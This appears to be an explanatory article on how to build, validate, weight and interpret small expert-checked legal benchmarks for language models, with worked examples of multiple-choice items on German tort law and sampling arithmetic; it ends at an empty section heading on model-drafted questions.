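# Small expert-validated test sets for AI in law: building them, checking them and reading their results

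## What a small expert-validated legal test set is

A legal test set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of legal questions and answers that researchers use to measure how often an AI system gets the law right. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to users. A small expert-validated set has between a few dozen and a few hundred questions, chosen by hand. For each question, someone with legal training who did not write it checks both the question and the answer.

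Lawyers began building tests for language models in large numbers with LegalBench. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) presents 162 tasks from 36 sources, assembled after a public call for contributions in August 2022. Some tasks rework older public data, some come from unreleased files that legal scholars had coded for their own studies, and the rest were new. Earlier language programs had to be trained on many labelled examples for each task before anyone could test them, and labelling by lawyers is expensive. Newer models made these tests practical because they could attempt a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. A lawyer with an interesting question and fifty good examples of it, the size of the smallest LegalBench tasks, now had enough for a test.

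### The parts of an item

An item is one question in a test set, together with its answer options or its marking guide. Here is an invented one in the multiple-choice format:

> A person sues the US Department of Veterans Affairs in a federal trial court, in a civil case, and loses. How long does the person have to appeal?
>
> A. 14 days  B. 30 days  C. 60 days  D. 90 days

The key is the option that the set counts as correct, here C. The other three are distractors. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this same deadline as an example in *Position*, explaining that the ordinary period for a federal civil appeal is 30 days, but it is 60 when the United States or a federal agency is a party. B is the most useful distractor because someone who knows the general rule but misses the exception will choose it. D is almost useless because hardly anyone will choose it.

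In the open format, the system writes its own answer and a marker compares it with a guide, which can be long. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) has 413 open questions, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria (9.4 on average), and its model answers average 536 words. Some sets mix the formats. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes 1,042 items, with 305 multiple-choice, 682 semi-open and 55 fully open.

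The usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Scoring multiple-choice items takes no judgement, since the chosen letter either matches the key or does not. Open answers are harder to score this way. If an answer meets six of nine criteria, one team may record two thirds of a point and another a failure, so their percentages mean different things. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy as a standard measure for multiple-choice questions and automatic measures of textual similarity for open ones. Similarity is a poor guide in law, because an answer that wrongly gives the veteran 30 days to appeal differs from the correct one by a single word.

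### Why the answers need a lawyer

The appeal item also shows why a careful layperson with a search engine cannot safely write the answer key. The 30-day rule is real, easy to find and about appeals in federal civil cases, but it does not govern this case. Someone who checked only that the source was real and on topic would accept the wrong key, and every system that answered correctly would lose a point.

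Much of the difficulty comes from jurisdiction, the territory or court system whose law applies. Guha and colleagues note that the relevant rule may differ between California and New York, so a question that doesn't specify the jurisdiction may have two correct answers or none.

Dates cause the same trouble. In India, a 2018 amendment changed the rules on specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges had granted it at their discretion, but the amendment required them to grant it as a rule, with exceptions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) built 60 contract-law scenarios partly around this change. They report that the Supreme Court of India held in 2022 that the amendment applied only prospectively, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. A test writer who relied on the 2022 ruling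 for an answer key about an older contract would have had good authority at the time, but would have needed to withdraw the item two years later.

Uncertainty replaced the recalled ruling. This is another reason to involve lawyers, who can tell an unsettled question from one that is merely hard. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a separate label, "unsettled", for claims on which valid sources conflict or no controlling source decides the matter. Guha and colleagues instead limited LegalBench to questions with objectively correct answers, and acknowledge that it therefore does not help evaluate reasoning on which reasonable minds may differ. Limiting the questions this way is probably the only workable choice for a multiple-choice set, but it excludes a good deal of what clients pay lawyers for. Salinas et al. (2026) deliberately tested what LegalBench leaves out. Sixteen US law professors wrote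 40 questions of the kind that students ask in contracts courses, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and machine answers, with no single key to decide between them.

The word "expert" covers several jobs in this literature, so a reader should check which one a given set means. In one experiment in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026), a legal expert wrote the 60 questions. That is not the same as validating them, since writers tend to miss ambiguities in their own sentences. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), professional lawyers scored the models' answers to 50 questions. Their scores are better evidence about the answers than about the quality of the questions. *CrossLex* (2026) describes expert validation in the strict sense: two legally trained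 people independently reviewed each item, checking, among other things, whether the key follows from the law and whether the distractors are plausible but legally distinguishable. A set can also be built without experts of its own. The keys for the 238 four-option questions from Taiwan in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) came from two commercial solution manuals, and the researchers checked them against the official database of laws. Those keys may well be right, but confidence in them depends on the quality of the manuals rather than on expert review.

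### What expert time costs

Legal questions are plentiful, and a language model can draft a thousand in an afternoon. The test sets stay small mainly because checking the questions takes hours of lawyers' time.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few projects to publish how many hours its experts worked. It tests whether models notice that a layperson has left out an important fact. A model turned each of 432 Chinese civil judgments into two consultations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one missing a decisive detail. Two experts with master's degrees in law then reviewed the material. Each worked 49 hours at $15 an hour, for a total of 98 hours and $1,470.

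The two experts spent only 24 of their 98 hours checking the 432 test cases, an average of three minutes and twenty seconds per case. They spent 30 hours on consultations that students had written for a preliminary study, 14 on drafting sample dialogues for the model to imitate, and 30 on validating the automatic marker and the simulated client. For each test case, an expert had to compare the extracted facts with the judgment, read both consultations, correct them and remove any remaining personal details. That is a fast pace even if the drafts were mostly clean, and a reader who sees only "98 expert hours" will assume the checking was slower.

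Taranukhin and Shwartz budget far more time. They allow 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first annotator to mark the legal claims in the answers and link them to sources, and another 20 to 40 minutes for legal review and adjudication if the question is difficult. They estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions, or 30 to 60 minutes each. This in effect budgets for every question as a difficult one, though they warn that the hardest may take longer. For comparison, they cite LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 Chinese legal questions that needed more than 200 hours of professional review, an average of about six minutes per question.

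The estimates of three minutes and an hour differ mostly because the tasks differ. LexPilot's experts worked from a finished judgment that included the court's reasoning. The hour is budgeted for tracing several claims per question back to the law and deciding whether the law supports them. A new multiple-choice item probably takes between three minutes and an hour, and closer to an hour if the reviewer has to find the authority unaided.

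At 30 to 60 minutes per item, 120 items take 60 to 120 hours. That would cost $900 to $1,800 at LexPilot's rate, or $12,000 to $24,000 at an illustrative $200 an hour. A thousand items would take 500 to 1,000 hours. A second independent reviewer would add to all of these times and costs.

Some teams avoid paying experts by asking for volunteers. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, recruited human rights specialists who worked in exchange for an acknowledgement. Ten of the 17 people who answered their public call had the necessary two years of experience, and the team recruited six more through personal contacts. They planned for at least three experts to review each scenario, but so many reviewers dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings.

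### The range of sizes

The sets in the table below run from 30 items to tens of thousands. At the small end, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) uses 30 questions about contracts, which the researchers put to each model twelve times. LEXam is near the other end, and Thais and colleagues describe it as 7,537 questions from 340 law-school exams in English and German. The four-option part of LEXam used in *Thomson* (2026) has 1,655 items. Sets of this size usually start from existing material, such as old exams, or from drafts by a model. For CrossLex, for instance, models screened the candidate questions for agreement before any lawyer saw them.

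| Test set | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Scores, Different Decisions* | 30 | Contract documents |
| Salinas et al. | 40 | Questions from contracts courses |
| John and colleagues | 60 | Indian contract-law scenarios |
| *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* | 238 | Taiwanese civil and criminal law, four options |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 413 | Open research questions in eight areas of law |
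| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 1,042 | Ten areas of law, mixed formats |
| *CrossLex* | 6,149 | Comparison of legal systems |
| LEXam | 7,537 | Law-school exams |
| LegalBench | about 91,206 | 162 separate tasks |

The last figure, from Hu and colleagues, needs some care. LegalBench is large because it has many tasks, but each task is scored separately, and the average task has 563 examples, with as few as 50 in some. Other big sets also contain small subsets. *PLawBench* (2026) has 850 questions, but 750 of them are case analyses, and its result for drafting legal documents depends on 40. In the Colombian set, only 26 multiple-choice items cover criminal law. The arithmetic of small sets can therefore apply to large sets too, because it depends on the number of items behind each quoted percentage.

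### A worked example

An invented set of 120 multiple-choice items illustrates that arithmetic. Each item has four options and one key. The writers started from 60 seed cases and wrote two items from each. A seed case is the real or textbook case, note or provision from which they write one or more items. The set covers six areas of law, each with 20 items from ten seed cases.

Two AI systems take the test. System A answers 78 items correctly and System B answers 87.

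| | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing, on average | 30 of 120 | 25.0% |
| System A | 78 of 120 | 65.0% |
| System B | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |

B leads by nine items, or 7.5 percentage points. Each item counts for 0.83 percentage points on the whole set and five within a single area, so one wrong answer in the family-law key, for example, would raise or lower a system's family-law score by five points.

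Would a competent lawyer defend each item's keyed answer for the stated place and date? If so, what can we learn from 120 such items about A, B and the nine-item difference between them?

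## Choosing seed cases and dividing them among areas of law

The 60 seed cases in the invented set are a sample from thousands of cases and provisions the writers could have used, and we can generalize System A's 65% to the rest only to the extent that the 60 resemble them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, partly to see how their items were sampled. In 12.3% of them the items came only from easily available data, and just 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues also argue that a small, well-sampled set can support better conclusions than a large one, which is encouraging for a team that has the resources for only 60 seeds. But random sampling requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of legal questions. Every available source leaves some questions out and overrepresents others.

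### Legal commentaries

A legal commentary is a reference work that explains a statute or treaty provision by provision and reports the cases and disputes on each. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (Prior, Wais and Grabmair, 2026) describes the German kind. A commentary on the German Civil Code has one chapter for each provision, from § 1 to § 2385. Each chapter quotes the provision and then discusses the questions that have arisen in applying it. Under § 823(1), which covers liability for injuring another person's health, one question is whether psychological trauma from witnessing an event counts as an injury to health. The chapter collects definitions, court decisions and the arguments on both sides.

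The note saves a test writer a lot of work by identifying a legal question, showing whether lawyers disagree about it and citing the authority. A reviewer can then check the answer key against that source instead of searching for one. Commentaries also discuss problems that no court has decided yet.

The chapters can also serve as a list to sample from, and they cover law that seldom comes before a top court. Prior and colleagues looked at 4,555 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice that cite the Civil Code. Half of the Code's provisions appear in three decisions or fewer, while § 823 appears in 509. A writer who drew provisions in proportion to those citations would pick § 823 about 170 times as often as a provision that appears in three decisions. Drawing chapters at random avoids this, though it will use some seeds on provisions that are rarely litigated.

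A less visible drawback of commentaries is that they lean towards leading cases, because a note usually cites the decision that established a point and skips the routine ones that followed. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test set, cites a study by Dahl and colleagues of 15,000 US federal cases, in which models gave invented answers 58% to 88% of the time, at rates that varied with the level of the court and the prominence of the case. If models do best on famous cases, as one would expect, seeds from a commentary will inflate their scores.

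The commentary itself may also be in the training data. Many German commentaries are in commercial databases, which perhaps makes them less likely than free court decisions to have been used for training, but outsiders can't check what developers of closed models trained on. Commentaries also lag behind the law because authors update them by hand, and Prior and colleagues describe even the online editions as slow to be updated.

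Prior and colleagues tried to fix the lag by having language models write commentaries directly from court decisions, which takes minutes. A legally trained member of their team rated the commentaries about 3.5 out of 5 for how well the citations supported the text. None of the commentaries weighed competing interpretations, so they are a poor source of seed cases for now, because the writer most needs to know which points are in dispute.

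At least one legal test set, *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), took its seed cases from commentaries. It tests whether models can handle changes in Korean law. One type of question gives a judgment and a later change in the law, and asks at what dates a court could have reached a similar result. A researcher picked the seed cases by reading commentaries in legal databases, together with the provisions and studies of the case law. Each pair of seed cases shows courts reaching different conclusions before and after a change in the law.

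The team then widened the pool with a keyword search for cases on the same issues, which found 569 candidates. GPT-5 removed those in which the keyword was incidental, leaving 293. It then classified each outcome as closer to the old law or the new, and the researchers dropped cases where it reported confidence below 0.6. A researcher read the remaining 136 and kept 100, including the 20 seeds. The commentaries therefore determined which legal issues the set covers, but four fifths of the cases came through the keyword search and GPT-5's filtering. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. This filtering may favour cases that are easy for GPT-5 to classify, although the researchers introduced it only to remove unrelated cases.

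### Study collections, manuals and textbooks

*TriBench-Ko* has a cleaner selection rule. It consists of 1,414 true-or-false items about tasks in a judge's work, such as summarising a decision or finding relevant precedents. The researchers drew cases at random from a collection that the Council of Korean Law Schools publishes for bar candidates. They wanted cases that lawyers regard as representative and that cover the main areas of law, without the bias of searching the full Supreme Court database by keyword.

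The random draw stops researchers from picking favourites, but it can't select a case that the council left out. Every Korean bar candidate studies the listed cases, so notes and summaries of them are probably plentiful online. The list is close to ideal for measuring the legal knowledge that a new lawyer should have, though it's a weaker basis for predicting how a model will do on an obscure appeal.

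In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) used a practice manual, the Criminal Charge Book, which the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia produces for judges. They were testing retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. They split the book into 4,876 passages, drew passages at random and wrote 100 questions by hand. As far as possible, each question requires its own passage and no other. They also worded each question as differently from its passage as they could, so that a search program could not succeed by matching words.

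Both rules affect what the scores mean. Drawing passages at random favours topics that take up more of the book, so an offence with a long explanation gets more questions even if prosecutors rarely charge it. The wording rule makes the search step harder, and the main finding is that the search step matters most. Average correctness was 94.0% with a search model called Kanon 2 Embedder, against 76.5% and 74.0% with models from OpenAI and Google. Switching the language model that wrote the answers changed the average by only 1.6 points. Butler and Butler disclose that the company they founded makes Kanon 2 Embedder and paid for the benchmark, and they have released the questions and results. The gap between the search models is too large to dismiss, but they designed the questions to be hard to match. It might be smaller on questions that borrow the words of the law, as a lawyer's often do.

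Textbooks and past exams are the easiest sources to use. Textbook cases have tidy facts and clear rules because they were chosen for teaching, and exam questions often come with model answers. The drawback is that both circulate widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the law questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions, fell by 19.8 points when the researchers made the references in the questions indirect. They conclude that much of the original performance came from familiarity with particular phrasings. Some of the drop may also have occurred because indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone.

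Some teams hold back the newest exam papers for this reason. *GreekBarBench* (2025) has 310 questions from Greek bar exams and keeps the 22 from 2024 as a semi-private test. This protects those questions for a while, but there are very few of them.

### Recent judgments

The obvious remedy is to use cases that are newer than the model's training data. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using 30 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. Their early experiments had shown that models memorised cases, especially popular ones, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards. The model they tested, GPT-5.4, had a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, so they estimate that roughly half of the cases could have been in its training data.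 They expect little memorisation, because few people had discussed these judgments, but they can't rule it out. A model with a later cutoff could have been trained on all 30.

Using whatever cases a court has decided recently also means accepting its mix of outcomes. Raina and colleagues report results for 22 of the 30 cases. The court found a violation in 77% of those 22, so a program that always answered "violation" would have scored the same percentage. GPT-5.4 matched that score with two of the three prompts and got one more case right with the third. A team that drew on a longer period could have balanced violations and non-violations, but it would have had to include older cases that models may have memorized.

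*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) offers evidence of how much this memory matters. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of US items in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the holding, or legal ruling, of the case that the passage cites. When the model saw only the citation of that case, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, far above chance. But replacing every case name and citation in the full passage with a fictitious one lowered the tested models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The models remembered many of the cases, but the passage usually contained enough information to pick the holding without that memory.

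A short multiple-choice question gives the model no such passage, so exposure probably matters more there. A model that has read the leading case has learned some law, which the test is supposed to measure, but one that has read the question and its key may answer correctly without knowing the law. Writing new questions on old cases deals with the memorised key, but a set also needs some recent judgments to test how the model does on cases it has never seen. *LexGenius* (2025) used both recent Chinese exam questions and recent judgments to limit this exposure.

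Court registries provide millions of recent judgments, often with labels for the type of court, the subject or the outcome. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, built tasks from such labels and then audited them. Ovcharov left out the US and UK because they lacked structured labels, and Germany because the field for the area of law was empty. In the French task of predicting outcomes, 93% of the sampled decisions came from the top court. The text of a decision can also reveal the answer. A keyword search alone classified Dutch decisions by form with 96% accuracy because the form is named in the text. A writer who starts from a judgment should therefore restate the facts and leave out the court's text.

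### Questions from practitioners

Lawyers can also contribute questions from their own work. These are more likely to be new to the models and to concern problems that clients actually have. Coverage then depends on who volunteers, as it did with LegalBench's public call for contributions. If the most active contributors are tax lawyers, the set will contain many tax questions.

The quality of contributed questions also varies. Butler and Butler reviewed the legal questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a general test written by subject experts, and judged most of them inappropriate, badly framed or paired with a wrong answer. In their main example, two brothers split a plot of land and recorded the wrong deeds. The question asks who owns which lot but doesn't name a jurisdiction, and Butler and Butler think the official answer is also almost certainly wrong. They were promoting their own benchmark,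 but any reader can see that the jurisdiction is missing. An organiser could have caught the omission by asking each contributor for the provision and authority behind the answer.

### Leaving out disputed cases

Most teams drop disputed cases, whatever the source. To get consistent and objective answers, Jung and colleagues excluded cases with controversial interpretations or only minor changes in the law, and kept those with plenty of commentary. They list the exclusion among their limitations. For *TriBench-Ko*, three attorneys and the original annotator discussed each item and discarded those they could not agree on.

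That suits multiple-choice items, but the score then measures performance only on settled points. Suppose a commentary lists 100 points of law, lawyers disagree about 30 of them, and the writers take seeds only from the other 70. If a system scores 65% and the seeds are typical of those 70, it gets about 65% of the settled points right. Across all 100 points, it could handle as few as 45.5% properly, if it mishandles every disputed point, or as many as 75.5%, if it handles every one well. Better questions on the settled points would not narrow that range.

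Excluding questions on which courts disagree also hides overconfidence. A system that answers every question with complete confidence loses no points for doing so, because "the courts disagree" is never the correct answer in such a set. A client with a disputed claim would want to know about the disagreement.

Leaving out disputed points of law can also distort comparisons between areas. If lawyers dispute half of the points in one area and a tenth in another, the test omits far more of the first area, and what remains may be unusually easy. A system could then score the same in both areas but pose very different risks to someone relying on it. Test writers can at least record how many candidates they rejected as disputed in each area, which takes almost no effort.

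Settled law isn't always easy, though. In the questions about dates in CALRK-Bench, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting was right 60.0% of the time when the new law governed the case and 5.3% when the old law did. At its highest setting, the figures were 76.7% and 49.3%. The published average gives the two groups equal weight. The same model would have scored much higher on a set whose seeds all came from cases under the new law.

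### Equal numbers or numbers that follow practice

The invented set has ten seeds and 20 items in each of six areas. An alternative is to divide the seeds in proportion to how much work lawyers do in each area. The table uses invented shares for a general practice, and results for Systems A and B that add up to their totals of 78 and 87.

| Area | Share of practice | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
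| Family | 30% | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Criminal | 25% | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Contract | 20% | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Employment | 10% | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Tort | 10% | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Property | 5% | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Average with equal weights | | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| Average with practice weights | | 69.5% | 67.3% |

To get the last row, multiply each area's accuracy by its share of practice and add the results. For System A:

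0.30 × 80 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 55 = 69.5

B leads by 7.5 points with equal weights and A leads by about two points with practice weights, even though the answers are the same. The equal average describes performance across six areas of law, while the practice average estimates performance on the questions this office receives, assuming the items within each area resemble its work.

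The writers could also set the number of items in each area by its practice share. Of the 120 items, 36 would then be on family law and only six on property, so each property item would be worth almost 17 points of the property score. Twenty items are already few for judging a single area, and six are close to useless. Keeping 20 per area and applying the weights afterwards avoids this, but each family item then moves the overall average by 1.5 points and each property item by 0.25. A wrong answer key in family law therefore distorts the overall average six times as much as one in property law.

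A legal aid office, a commercial firm and a supreme court see very different mixtures of cases, so a team that wants its test set to reflect practice has to choose whose practice to follow. For a small set, equal numbers of cases from each area of law are probably the better default, as long as the team publishes the score for each area. Readers who know their own caseload can then weight the scores to match it.

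*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 items built from Thai court decisions in 17 areas of law. Securities and finance has the fewest items, with 56, while criminal law and family and succession law have the most, with 146 each. The overall score is the plain average of the 17 area scores, so one securities item counts 2.6 times as much as one family item. The public ranking uses a separate selection of 500 items, with 29 or 30 in each area, which removes nearly all of that difference.

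The areas of law differ in more than subject. In the full set, 69 of the 74 narcotics items rely on law that Thailand has repealed, compared with one of the 146 items in family and succession. If a model does badly on narcotics, the cause may be the age of the law rather than the subject. The selection rules also affected which cases were included. Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted candidate cases by decade and by whether the law had since changed. A language model then selected challenging cases in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions, and excluded purely factual disputes and procedural rulings. The resulting set is a demanding test of legal reasoning, but its mix of cases differs from a Thai court's usual caseload.

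*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) describes LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 machine-written questions on European Union law, with 161 in each of seven groups. Each group covers one relation between two legal acts, such as one repealing, correcting or extending the other. Because the groups are equal in size, the average over items is the same as the average over groups. But the equal sizes balance only the feature the designers chose, the relation between acts. Regulations make up 54.3% of the source documents and directives only 5.9%. A correction to a regulation also counts as much as a repeal, whatever their importance in practice.

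The weighting can matter even when the groups look similar in size. One task in CALRK-Bench is about why courts changed their position, and its 100 items fall into four groups of 28, 28, 26 and 18. GPT-5 at its lowest setting scored 48.7% overall. Weighting the groups equally would raise its score to 52.3%, because it did best on the smallest group.

A small test set can't be balanced on every feature at once. In *TriBench-Ko*, most combinations of task and risk have about ten source items or fewer, spread over up to ten areas of law, so there is roughly one item per area. This provides variety but is too few to support conclusions about any single area. In the invented set, dividing the 60 seeds by six areas, two levels of court and two periods would create 24 groups averaging 2.5 seeds each. It makes more sense to fix the number of seeds per area, then check the other features for obvious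 gaps.

### From a commentary note to a selection log

A selection log has one entry for every seed the team considers, including those it rejects. The note on psychological trauma under § 823(1) could supply one of the ten tort seeds.

The writer begins with the authority, and here the lag in commentaries matters. For decades, the Federal Court of Justice allowed such claims by close relatives of a victim only if their suffering went beyond what relatives normally experience. On 6 December 2022 it dropped that requirement for psychological harm that amounts to an illness. A commentary from 2021 would have stated the older rule, which would now give the wrong key. The entry might look like this:

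| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Germany |
| Provision | Civil Code, § 823(1), "health" |
| Legal point | Can a close relative's mental illness count as an injury to health if it is no worse than relatives normally suffer? |
| Source | Commentary chapter on § 823, with edition and year |
| Authority | Federal Court of Justice, VI ZR 168/21: yes |
| Date of authority | 6 December 2022 |
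| Law last checked | 1 December 2026 |
| Area | Tort |
| Status | Settled at the Federal Court; older decisions differ |
| Decision | Keep |

The team needs a rule, fixed in advance, for assigning each seed to an area of law. This claim could arise from a road accident, a crime or a medical error, so a writer who is short of criminal-law seeds might file it under criminal law. Assigning each seed by its governing provision prevents this.

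Deciding the status takes more judgement. Prior and colleagues explain that the Federal Court's reasoning does not formally bind other German courts and in theory has the same weight as a scholar's argument. "Settled" therefore means that other courts will very probably follow it. If the reviewers found serious resistance in the lower courts, they would change the status to "disputed" and the decision to "reject", but keep the entry in the log. How close a relative must be is a separate legal point and gets its own entry.

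The log also needs the date of the law that governs the case, because that law may have changed since. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a Thai case in which an insured woman died and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A log with only the section number would therefore support either answer. Of the Thai Supreme Court decisions that the researchers checked, 67.1% cite law that has since changed. They also audited 53 legal benchmarks and found that only ten give a full date for every item, and nine identify the version of the statute behind the answer.

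## Turning a case into a question with one defensible answer

The log entry on psychological trauma names a legal point and the judgment that settles it. A writer in a hurry might turn it into this question:

> A car killed Anna's brother. She was devastated and became depressed. Can she get compensation?
>
> A. No, because the car did not hit her.
>
> B. Yes.
>
> C. Yes, if her depression amounts to an illness, because the courts no longer require suffering beyond what relatives normally experience.
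>
> D. None of the above.

The writer meant C to be the correct answer, but a German lawyer could defend B and an English lawyer might well defend A. Six steps lead to a better version of the question.

1. Isolate one legal issue. In Germany "compensation" covers at least two claims here. Anna may have a claim for injury to her own health under § 823(1), and since 2017 § 844(3) has also given people close to someone who died a payment for their grief, with no illness required. In the new version the victim survives, which rules out the payment, and the question names § 823(1). A mother replaces the sister, because how close a relative must be is a separate entry in the log.
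2. Fix the jurisdiction and the date. English courts generally allow such claims only if the relative was present at the accident or its immediate aftermath, so Anna would probably lose there. A German court would have applied a stricter rule before December 2022.
3. State every fact the answer needs. The draft leaves out whether the driver was at fault and whether "depressed" means sadness or a diagnosed illness, and option C fills the second gap with an "if". The new version moves the diagnosis into the facts. It also says that most parents would have suffered as badly. Without that fact the old and new rules could give the same answer, and the item would not show which one a system had applied.
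4. Write the key, with one reason, and record its authority. The judgment goes in the item's file, where a reviewer can find it, and stays out of the question.
5. Write three distractors that each rest on a specific legal mistake, in the same form as the key and about as long. In the draft, C is so much longer than the others that a system could pick it without knowing any law.
6. Place the key evenly. In a set of 120 items it should stand 30 times in each position. If it stood at C in 48 of them, a program that always answered C would score 40%.

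The result might look like this:

> Apply German law as it stood on 1 December 2026. In March 2024 a careless driver seriously injured a ten-year-old boy, who survived. Seeing the accident caused his mother to develop depression, which a psychiatrist diagnosed. Most parents would have suffered as badly.
>
> Is the mother's depression an injury to her health under § 823(1) of the Civil Code?
>
> A. No, because the driver did not injure her physically.
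>
> B. No, because most parents would have suffered as badly.
>
> C. Yes, because her depression is an illness in itself.
>
> D. Yes, because a parent's grief is enough by itself.

| Distractor | The mistake behind it |
|---|---|
| A | Reads "health" as bodily health only |
| B | Applies the rule that the Federal Court of Justice dropped in December 2022 |
| D | Confuses an injury to health with the payment for grief after a death |

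Someone who knows only that the answer is yes still has to choose between C and D. The second item from this seed can change one fact, so that the psychiatrist finds deep grief but no illness and the answer becomes no. A system that merely associates the 2022 judgment with "yes" will get this second item wrong.

The sixth step is harder when the options are numbers. In the item on federal appeals, the options run from 14 days to 90, and the best distractor, 30 days, comes before the key, 60 days. The key can't be A unless the writer lists the numbers out of order or drops that distractor, so other items have to supply the missing A keys.

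### How bar examiners write and try out questions

Most of these repairs follow rules that the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) has used for years. The NCBE is a non-profit that produces the Multistate Bar Examination, a 200-question multiple-choice test that most US states use in licensing lawyers. *Changes in Multiple-Choice Examination Programs* (The Bar Examiner, August 2008) lists the rules. For example, the fact pattern must contain all the necessary facts, the options should be parallel, and no option may amount to "none of the above".

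The same article shows a contracts question before and after editing. In the question, a secretary has typed that a buyer will buy all the computer chips he "desires" instead of "requires". One distractor originally gave two reasons why the seller would lose: the buyer's promise was illusory, and a rule of evidence kept out the earlier oral agreement. The edited version keeps only the first reason, so a candidate who picks it has made one identifiable mistake.

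In a sample question from Hill's *MBE Test Development* (2015), a brother and sister own land jointly, the sister mortgages her share, and the brother dies. The correct answer is that ownership depends on which theory of mortgages the jurisdiction follows. That is fair to candidates who ought to know that states differ, but it would be a poor pattern to copy in a test set that names the jurisdiction in every item. The correct answer also stands out because it is the only option that doesn't name an owner.

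A question can take three years to get from draft to exam. In 2019–2020 the exam had 44 volunteer drafters on seven subject committees, of whom 28 were law teachers, nine judges and seven practising lawyers. The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* (2019) describes how each drafter works alone on assigned topics and cites an authority for every item. An editor, who is also a lawyer, then checks the answer key and looks for a second defensible answer. Outside reviewers comment on the item before the full committee revises it.

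Candidates then try the questions out without knowing it. On each exam, 25 of the 200 questions are unscored trials. Different booklets carry different trial questions, so one sitting can test many more than 25. Hill describes 100 being tested in a single sitting when each exam had only ten unscored places. Kane and Southwick (2019) explain that the NCBE looks at how many candidates answered correctly, whether the strongest candidates did better than the rest, and how each distractor performed. The committee rewrites or retires the questions that fail.

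### Options that point back to statements

At three distractors per item, the invented set needs 360 plausible legal mistakes. LEXam's builders found a way to avoid writing any. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, started from 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions in law exams at the University of Zurich. Three of the researchers split them into stems, which give the context, and statements that are each true or false. They then drew two to five statements at random for each item and used combinations of them as the options. For the German case, such an item might read:

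> Which of these statements about § 823(1) are correct?
>
> i. A mental illness can be an injury to health.
>
> ii. A close relative must suffer more than relatives normally do.
>
> iii. Grief without illness is an injury to health.
>
> A. i only  B. i and iii  C. ii only  D. None of the statements

One option is the correct combination, here A, and the program picks the wrong options at random from all the other combinations. This method turned the 761 original questions into 4,696 items.

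This method needs no new legal judgement, because the exam already establishes whether each statement is true. It can produce versions of the same question with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. An option such as "i and iii" contains no law, so its wording should provide few clues to the answer for a model that sees the options without the question, though only an options-only test can confirm this. But one wrong judgement about a statement invalidates every item that uses it.

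The main drawback of showing only four options is that a model can often choose the right answer with partial knowledge. Five true-or-false statements allow 32 combinations, of which a four-option item shows the right one and three wrong ones. If a model knows whether one statement is true and nothing about the rest, it can rule out about half of the wrong options, and guessing among the remaining options gives the right answer 47% of the time. If it knows two statements, it is right 70% of the time. If the item showed all 32 combinations, knowing two statements would leave eight options and a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly.

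Fan and colleagues tested this on 385 five-statement questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options, 51.6% with eight, 45.2% with sixteen and 35.6% with 32. The researchers warn that standard multiple-choice tests may overstate models' ability. We would also expect scores to fall this way if the model knew some of the statements and not others. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right about 35% of the time.

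The NCBE bans this format, probably in part because candidates can eliminate options without knowing the whole answer. Its drafters also avoid negative questions, such as "Which statements are incorrect?" LEXam includes negative questions, and all the models did worse on them, with the small ones scoring close to chance. A negative question therefore tests how a model handles the word "incorrect" as well as what it knows about law.

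When the options are full legal propositions, a wrong choice helps show how the system went wrong. A system that picks B in the item about the mother has probably applied the old rule, whereas one that picks "ii only" may have misjudged two statements for unrelated reasons. The extra writing seems worth it for a set of 120 items, but it would be hard to manage for several thousand.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

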